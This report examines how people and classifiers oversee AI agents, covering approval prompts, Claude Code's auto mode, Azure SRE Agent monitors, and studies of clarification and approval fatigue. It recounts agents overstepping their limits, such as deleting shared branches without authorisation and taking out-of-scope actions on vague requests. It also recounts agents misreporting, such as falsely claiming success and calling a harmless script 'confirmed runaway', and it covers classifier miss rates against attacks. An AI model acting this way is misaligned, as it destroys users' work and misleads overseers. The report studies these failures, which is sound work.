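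Much supervision happens after a turn has ended. In the same data, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in roughly 46% of their prompts. A language model identified this pushback, and its labels matched human ones in 79 of 100 test cases. A reactive agent makes such review easy because it stops and hands back its work. Review works well for code, which a developer can test and revert, but it comes too late for a payment meant for Hartmann Paper that has already reached the wrong account.

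Some users also approve commands long before the agent runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated checker would replace approval prompts by default for many subscribers from August. It also reported that in June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any command. A developer may therefore have approved a command months before the agent runs it, while working on something else.

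### Human involvement outside Claude Code

In the API data, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

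The true level of human involvement could be higher or lower than Anthropic's estimates. Anthropic checked Claude's labels and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, Claude may count a person's message that appears in a transcript only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. But a customer may review an agent's work after it leaves the API, and Anthropic would have no record of that.

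The 0.8% figure amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. It is a share of calls, so agents that make many calls count more heavily. If an agent reads 99 records and then emails a customer in each task, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every task ends with an irreversible action. Some of the sampled calls may have been simulations or security tests, which Anthropic could not distinguish from real use.

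These percentages cover a mix of agents, including some that start work without being asked. Claude scored groups of similar API calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for users averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores support the earlier point that a less autonomous agent can be riskier.

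### How much one request can authorise

A reactive agent starts only when asked, but the request may leave most of the later choices to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Prompts from users Claude rated as novices led to about five actions, compared with 12 for experts.

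Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. These shares also depend on how a model interpreted each transcript. Over the same period, deploying, configuring and running software grew from 14% to 21% of sessions. In that work, a poor execution decision can affect a live system as well as draft code.

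One case in Anthropic's internal incident log shows how a decision about execution can determine the harm. Programmers use branches to keep separate versions of a project's code. Local branches are on one person's machine, while remote branches are on a server that a team usually shares. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent proceeded as follows:

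1. It listed the remote branches, although the user may have meant only the local ones.
2. It constructed a pattern to select branches. A matching name doesn't show whether a colleague still needs the branch.
3. It issued a command to delete the branches.

The agent started only when someone asked, and every step was related to the request. Anthropic still concluded that the user had not authorised the deletion, because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. A colleague with a recent copy could restore a deleted branch, but the user could not count on anyone having one.

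Anthropic's automated checker treats any action the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if the action serves the user's goal. For example, "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. Consent to one action also doesn't cover a broader one, so a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch.

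Approving each action would have given the user a chance to stop the deletion, if they had read the command closely. Watching the agent would have protected them less, because a single command can delete many branches before anyone can interrupt it. Anthropic's case for monitoring is therefore strongest when harm builds up over many steps or when the user can undo it.

### When agents guess

Experiments with deliberately vague requests suggest that the branch deletion was not an isolated error. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 software operations tasks, including deleting stale branches. They varied how clearly each version stated the action, the target and the possible extent of the damage, and let the agents act without confirmation. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong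 object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Agents were only slightly less likely to act when the instructions placed the work on a shared or live system.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, to test the effect of naming the object to change. Some requests named it, while others referred to one or more tickets (entries in a task tracker), so the agent had to work out which objects were meant. The table gives the share of requests that led an agent to propose at least one action outside the permitted scope.

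| How the request identified the target | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Through one ticket | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| Through a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| Through a range of tickets, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

Each percentage is based on only 32 requests, so small differences mean little. But all three agents did much better when the request named the target. Both experiments used tasks chosen to expose ambiguity, so they do not show how often agents make errors in everyday use.

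### When the agent stops to ask

The agent in the branch case could have asked which branches the user meant. Anthropic considers such questions an important form of oversight and trains Claude to ask them. In its February data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. The company also acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the count.

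Of Claude's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get approval before acting. The last two reasons, which cover the kind of question that the branch request needed, account for only about a quarter of its stops.

Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification less often than Anthropic did, in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. The two studies covered different users and periods and may have counted questions differently. But because their results disagree, Anthropic's finding that the agent stops itself more often than people stop it may not hold for other groups of users.

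An agent may also not realise that it needs to ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. The scoring included restrictions that the request no longer mentioned, so the drop in compliance partly reflects rules that the agents had no way of knowing.

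Huang and colleagues then estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped if a user had answered them fully. For each run, let C be 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if it didn't. Let J be 1 if it completed the task within the constraints and 0 otherwise, and let F be the same agent's average success with full instructions. The estimated result after clarification is

J′ = (1 − C)J + CF

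so the gain is J′ − J = C(F − J). If the agent never asks, C is 0 and the gain is 0, however useful an answer would have been. Huang and colleagues found that clarification could rescue unfinished work but would leave most constraint violations in place. A likely reason is that a missing goal stops the work, which prompts a question, whereas an agent can finish a task without noticing a missing prohibition. The request to clean up branches had this second kind of gap.

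The harness can also make an agent check with the user more often. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four coding agents on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained both rubbish and the only copy of a live system's passwords. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took unauthorised actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three agents, whose harnesses were more permissive, did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness, so the model alone did not explain the differences between products.

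### Stating the limits in the request

Users can also prevent guessing by stating what the agent may change. Yang and colleagues added to each request a statement of the permitted environment, owner and software component. For branch tasks, the statement named protected branches instead of a component. With these limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope, Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions rose from 0% to 17.1% on matched tasks.

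Yang and colleagues derived their statements from the benchmark's correct answers, so each one was complete and accurate. They did not test partial or mistaken ones, which real users are likely to write. A request to "delete only my local branches that are already merged" would have protected the shared server in Anthropic's example, but a user who doesn't realise the agent can reach that server has little reason to specify "local".

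## Monitors that start work themselves and wait for approval

A language model produces output only when the harness queries it, so an agent that acts without a request needs something to start its loop. In a semi-autonomous agent, ordinary software starts the loop when an event occurs, at a scheduled time, or at short regular intervals (a "heartbeat"). Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, cite a pre-LLM precedent for this in autonomic computing, where programs adapted themselves by repeatedly monitoring, analysing, planning and executing.

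An instruction to watch for changes to suppliers' bank details stays in force until someone withdraws it, whereas a request to find the Hartmann Paper invoice ends when the agent answers. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference "work persistence". One instruction to a monitor can therefore start thousands of runs, many of them when nobody is watching.

### Events, schedules and heartbeats

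OpenClaw, a personal agent that people message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, supports all three triggers. The examples come from its *Automation* guide.

| Trigger | What starts a run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A signal from other software | An email arrives from a permitted sender |
| Schedule | The clock, for a specific job | The agent sends a report at 9 a.m. |
| Heartbeat | The clock, for an open-ended check | Every 30 minutes, the agent looks for anything that needs attention |

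With an event or a schedule, a person decides in advance what justifies a run. With a heartbeat, the person decides how often the agent looks and can give it a checklist, but the model judges whether anything it finds matters. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the current version works as follows:

1. During setup, OpenClaw creates a job named "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes.
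2. When the job is due, the harness waits until the agent is idle. It then queries the model, adding a private note that can hold a checklist. If the checklist is explicitly empty, the harness skips the run.
3. The model works through the checklist, using tools where necessary.
4. If something needs attention, the model writes a message and the harness sends it to the owner. Otherwise the model returns a fixed code and the harness sends nothing. The model can also record a result in the job's history without notifying anyone.

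The agent can edit its own note during a run, so it can change what it looks for next time. But OpenClaw reduced the agent's initiative in August 2026 by removing an experiment that extracted follow-up tasks from conversations and raised them at the next heartbeat. Users now have to create such reminders explicitly.

The "all clear" code can cause errors. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* guide describes the July 2026 version, in which the harness discarded any reply that began or ended with the code and contained no more than 300 other characters. If the model mistakenly added the code to a short warning about Hartmann Paper's bank details, the owner would not receive it.

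Frequent checks also use many tokens (small units of text). A monitor that checks every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day. OpenClaw estimated that a run used about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history, but 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. The daily total is about 4.8 million tokens with the history and at most 240,000 without it. An event that occurs at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average for the next check. Halving the interval would halve that wait but double the token use.

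*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with 100 monitoring tasks on simulated websites, such as watching a jobs page and applying when a suitable post appeared. In 20 tasks the awaited event never happened, and the agent passed only if it was still waiting at the end. Some agents had a tool that paused them for a chosen time, and others had one that watched the page and resumed them when a condition was met. Across three models, completion rates ranged from 46% to 75%. When the tasks lasted 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% with the pausing tool and 69% with the watching tool, and the pausing tool cost about ten times as much ($4.65 against $0.48). A better tool can therefore improve monitoring without a better model. But these tasks lasted minutes, so they don't show how reliably an agent can watch for weeks.

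### Review mode in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent monitors cloud systems and repairs faults. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. When Microsoft made the product generally available in 2026, it reported running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services.

The agent has two modes. In Review mode, it proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Separate permissions determine which systems the agent can reach.

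According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent defaults to Review, but each incident response plan, which specifies the alerts the agent handles and how, defaults to Autonomous. In March 2026, plans defaulted to Review, and the agent's general setting limited how much autonomy any plan could have. By June, Microsoft had changed the default for plans to Autonomous and made the general setting a fallback. Microsoft still recommends Review for production incidents and advises customers to start with it for two to four weeks. A team that accepts the default for a new plan will therefore skip the approval step that Microsoft recommends.

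### One incident from alert to repair

*Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent* (Samaddar, 2026) gives a timed account of a staged incident in Review mode. Samaddar cut a web application off from its database by disabling the database's public network access.

| Stage | Time (UTC) | What happened | What the agent could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 07:59 | Azure Monitor, a separate alerting service, raised an alert about failed health checks | Acknowledge the alert, which it did within a second |
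| Diagnosis | 08:00–08:10 | The agent found that all 80 recent calls to the database had failed, confirmed that the network path worked, and found public access disabled | Read logs and settings, and run connection tests |
| Proposal | After 08:10 | The agent offered three repairs, with ratings for speed and security | Choose and describe the options |
| Approval | 08:16 | Samaddar chose the fastest repair | Nothing; it had to wait |
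| Execution | 08:17 | The agent enabled public access and added a firewall rule | Carry out the approved repair |
| Check | 08:20 | All 65 new calls to the database succeeded | Query the logs and report recovery |

The approval step let Samaddar choose among three repairs. He approved the one the agent had rated least secure, which admitted traffic from any Azure service. He advises using a stricter option in production. The agent's final check tested only whether the application could reach the database, so it could not have detected that the repair exposed the database too widely.

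The proposal listed three repairs but did not include finding out who had disabled public access or why. In this case Samaddar had done it himself, but in a real company a security team might have done it deliberately. An approver could deny all three repairs and investigate, but would have to think of that themselves.

Approval took six of the roughly 20 minutes between alert and recovery. In Samaddar's second test, on an overloaded machine, the agent waited 32 minutes for permission to list the busiest processes. That command changed nothing, but the agent ran it through a tool that can execute any script. A monitor that starts within seconds can still be slow if nobody is available to approve its work.

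*Azure Monitor in Azure SRE Agent* (Suri, 2026) shows the same product in Autonomous mode. After Microsoft staff deliberately set a wrong password, the agent found the fault, retrieved the correct access key, replaced the stored password and restarted the affected software. It did this without waiting for approval, so nobody reviewed its use of the key beforehand.

### Choices the approval step leaves to the agent

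Microsoft limits Review mode's approval buttons to infrastructure operations, so the agent can send emails, post to Teams (Microsoft's workplace chat service) and query outside data without asking. It could tell customers about an outage before an engineer had confirmed the cause. Administrators can add rules for individual tools, but Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* says users can also exempt a tool from approval within one conversation, unless an administrator has blocked it. The exemption takes effect immediately, even in Review mode.

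People decide which alerts reach the agent. Samaddar's plan accepted only alerts of one severity with "health" in the title, so an alert titled "Checkout unavailable" would not have started a run. But the agent can influence these choices. Microsoft suggests a weekly task in which the agent reviews past alerts and recommends new thresholds or suppression periods. If engineers accept a mistaken recommendation, the agent may never receive the alert that would have revealed the mistake.

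According to Microsoft, the agent also judges whether an alert is a false positive and whether to act on it. If it wrongly decides that no repair is needed, it submits nothing for approval. It also has tools to close alerts. Repeated alerts can go unseen too, because a default setting in the harness adds any repeat within three hours to the existing investigation. In Suri's test, one alert fired seven times but produced a single investigation and no further notifications. This saves work when the cause is the same, but a new fault that triggers the same alert will look like a repeat. Microsoft therefore recommends turning the setting off for critical alerts.

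The agent also decides how to describe a problem. Microsoft's *Automate Incident Response* promotes this as a benefit because engineers review "conclusions, not raw metrics". Samaddar's second test shows the risk. He instructed the agent to stop certain scripts that had used more than 60 seconds of processor time. He reports that with such instructions the agent describes a script with 683 seconds as "exceeding 60s threshold - confirmed runaway". But that figure is the total since the script started, so a harmless script using 1% of one processor core would pass 60 seconds after 100 minutes. Samaddar knew these scripts were part of his test, but an engineer woken at night might trust the word "confirmed".

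Agents can also wrongly report success. *CURA* (2026) studied an agent that operates desktop software and found that it claimed to have completed the task in 64 of 71 failed runs. In 61 of the failed runs, it acknowledged no obstacle. A separate program that looked for signs of failure in the agent's behaviour gave a median warning of 31 steps. A monitor that repairs servers may have a different error rate, but an engineer should still confirm a repair from the system's own measurements.

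### Review load and missed events

A monitor that reports more false alarms takes up more of people's time, while one that stays silent more often may miss real events. Suppose a firm receives N alerts a day, of which a share p are real. The monitor passes on a share s of the real alerts and a share f of the false ones, and each review takes m minutes. Then:

Daily review time = mN[ps + (1 − p)f]

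Real events missed per day = Np(1 − s)

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any product. The firm receives 200 alerts a day, 10% of them are real, and each takes five minutes to review.

| Monitor | Real + false alerts reviewed | Daily review time | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on everything | 20 + 180 = 200 | 16 h 40 min | 0 |
| Moderate filter (s = 90%, f = 10%) | 18 + 18 = 36 | 3 h | 2 |
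| Strict filter (s = 70%, f = 5%) | 14 + 9 = 23 | 1 h 55 min | 6 |

Without a filter, the firm needs more than two people working eight-hour days to review alerts. The moderate filter cuts review time to three hours a day. The strict filter saves another 65 minutes but misses four more real events every day. Reviewers can't recover those events by checking proposals more carefully, because they never receive proposals for them. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

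The firm could check a sample of the alerts that the monitor suppressed. The moderate filter suppresses 164 a day, including the two real ones. Reviewing 20 at random would take 100 minutes and have about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the two, so sampling is a poor way to catch a particular missed event. Over several weeks, though, it would let the firm estimate how often the monitor wrongly suppresses alerts, which it cannot do from the approval records.

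### When an agent should interrupt

Even a correct message can arrive at a bad time. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 unrequested offers of help from a programming assistant. Programmers engaged with 53.3% of the offers and ignored or did not notice 34.7%, while 12.1% disrupted their work. Offers generally worked best between subtasks, but responding after every completed block of code produced too many offers. Treating a new comment or a selected passage as a sign that the programmer wanted help caused many false alarms.

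*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in everyday work. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant in a JetBrains code editor for five days. The assistant offered suggestions when a request was ambiguous, when a developer declined an AI edit, and after a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history. The study recorded 229 suggestions. Developers engaged with 52% of those that followed a commit but dismissed 62% of those made mid-task, such as after a declined edit. They took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret well-timed proactive suggestions, compared with 101.4 seconds for suggestions they had requested.

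Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the content of the suggestions also changed. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, while after a declined edit it followed up on something the developer had just rejected. Engagement also doesn't show that a suggestion was correct. The results support holding minor questions until a natural break, such as when a clerk finishes a batch of invoices, but not delaying a fraud warning that the clerk needs before releasing a payment.

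People in a group may disagree about when an agent should speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) criticises earlier tests for usually treating only one moment as correct. Its own test uses unscripted group conversations and the participants' judgements, and accepts several moments. *ProACT* (2026) compared an agent designed to detect problems in group work with a model that simply generated the next message. Where the test's labels called for an intervention, the specialised agent spoke less often than the model, but its contributions had a higher average quality score (3.99 against 3.49). Many of its apparent misses came at moments when another message might have repeated what the group was already doing, so counting every silence as an error would reward agents for talking too much.

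An agent can also ask fewer questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight models to between one and three questions on customer-service tasks. They measured the burden on users with a score that added penalties for unnecessary or hard-to-read questions. A language model judged the questions, and the researchers had checked its ratings against people's. The limits reduced this burden by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions. For the same burden on users, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much from their questions as the others. A limit on questions suits tasks where a small loss of performance is acceptable. It would be risky for payments if the agent guessed instead of asking.

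These studies mostly measure whether help was timely or useful. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined tests for agents that continuously observe their surroundings and found that none scored whether the agent had the authority to act. An assistant that read a mailbox without permission and then correctly warned a clerk about a fraudulent invoice would pass such a test.

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends that developers report which events their systems observed, how the systems filtered possible messages and how often they sent none. It also warns against treating every dismissed alert as false, because busy people may dismiss correct ones. A monitor that learned only from dismissals could start withholding correct warnings because earlier ones had arrived at a bad time.

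## Do approval prompts catch dangerous actions?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person answering it notices that something is wrong. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it measured how often people notice. In auto mode, most approval prompts are replaced by a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks the actions it reviews.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

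Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, which ran as follows:

1. Each tester worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not their own. Testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.
2. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.
3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.
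4. The classifier judged the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
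| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester reviewing the classifier's decisions would have added little. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline may reflect people tiring of prompts, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

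The study covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Interpreting the result therefore also requires the classifier's false-alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

### Approval fatigue in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had reported a rate of 93% in March and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

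If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still approves 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The experiment is stronger evidence because the right answer was known in advance.

Developers' own accounts suggest that they vary widely in how carefully they read approval prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent. People may overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers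 could be lower.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A developer who has clicked "allow" 40 times under deadline pressure hasn't necessarily decided that the agent should always have that permission. Software that learns permissions from past clicks could permanently allow actions that the developer approved only out of fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often review prevented damage.

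### How the classifier replaces the approver

Most actions never reach the classifier. As Anthropic described the design in March 2026, the harness sorts them into three groups:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. So do actions that a user's narrow rules already permit. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
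2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because a developer can review and reverse them later.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information and can overrule it. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not mislead the classifier.

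When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the decision returns to a person. If the agent has no user interface, the harness ends the run instead. Claude may also ask the user for permission after a single block. The same classifier checks work that passes between agents.

Users can keep some decisions for themselves. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "ask" and "deny" rules take effect before the classifier, so an action covered by an "ask" rule still produces a prompt. By August, Anthropic had also added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

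Under this arrangement, a person may hear about actions the classifier blocks, but gets no prompt when it wrongly allows a dangerous one. They can catch that mistake only by watching the agent or reviewing its work afterwards.

By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Non-interactive runs, agents built with Anthropic's development kit and the configuration for US health data still started in manual mode.

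### Error rates and an example with 10,000 actions

Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in March, using three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
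| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by an agent trying to help. It represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the set excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

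In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger. Its error was to conclude that the user had consented.

Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of the dangerous actions and blocks a share *a* of the harmless ones, the reviewer allows 10*m* dangerous actions and blocks 9,990*a* harmless ones.

| Reviewer and source of the rates | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
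|---|---|---|---|
| Person, August average | Not measured | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Person after 50 or more prompts, August | Not measured | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Classifier's first stage alone, March | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Both stages, March | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Classifier, August | Not measured | 8.9 | 1.1 |

These rates come from different tests, so the table is only an illustration. The 0.4% comes from ordinary work at Anthropic, the 17% from 52 selected mistakes, and the August figures from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Dangerous actions may also be much rarer or more common than one in a thousand.

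With both stages, the classifier blocks about 48 actions, of which eight are dangerous. The other 40 or so are tolerable because the agent usually needs just one retry after a false alarm. They would be more disruptive if each one stopped the work until a person answered.

In this example, the March classifier would be the worse choice if a person caught more than 83% of dangerous actions. It would also lose its advantage if agents in auto mode attempted about five times as many dangerous actions, since 8.6 is about five times 1.7. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which is far below a fivefold increase, although pull requests don't measure dangerous actions.

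### Does the August result hold outside the test?

Anthropic paid a vendor to run the study, and the result supports a product decision that Anthropic had already made. The company describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so it is unclear how the classifier would compare with people on subtler ones. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed on his blog that constant confirmation prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

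The testers also had little reason to protect the code. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the experiments showing automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contradictory information) used online workers who had no stake in the task. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it, and four others found none. Developers protecting their own live systems might therefore block far more than 13.6%.

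But low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because participants in two independent experiments also had nothing to lose and did much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people using a conventional approval prompt blocked 45% of unsafe requests.

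Harmful requests were common in both of those experiments, making up 7 of 18 requests in Yan's and half in Hossain and colleagues', so participants soon had reason to look for them. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to everyday use. The sessions also differed in length, and Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. The 13.6% figure is therefore best read as the result for one difficult situation, in which danger is rare and the reviewer has little at stake.

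Yan also tested a model as a first reviewer. It let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to a person, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group then blocked only 53.9% of those seven. Claude Code's auto mode usually avoids this problem by returning blocked actions to the agent instead of a person. But some approvals in Yan's study may have been reasonable. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that many people might welcome.

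Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

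Outside testing also improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Yan cites a separate stress test of auto mode by Zimo Ji and colleagues. When requests were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

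Anthropic's advice is more cautious than its headline comparison. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. In August the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice fits the 13.6% result only if such review differs from the kind that was tested. An engineer who reviews two database changes a day on a familiar system has a better chance of noticing a mistake than a tester answering a fiftieth prompt.

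### What a reviewer needs to see

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error caused by automation bias, for both human and AI reviewers. Reviewers make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as when a clerk approves a mistaken payment because the agent recommended it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag, such as when a clerk overlooks a changed bank account because the agent raised no warning.

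The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A prompt that takes one click to approve and ten minutes to investigate therefore encourages approval.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information would help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the final approval prompt contains no sign that the action breaks the user's instruction.

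They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
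| The same facts, organised around the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be due to chance. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the consequence screen, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

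The consequence screen also takes longer to read, so 100 decisions at the median times would take about 55 minutes, compared with about 27 minutes for the short description. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last through a whole working day. A firm that adopts such a screen would probably also need to reduce the number of prompts.

Clearer presentation can also give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

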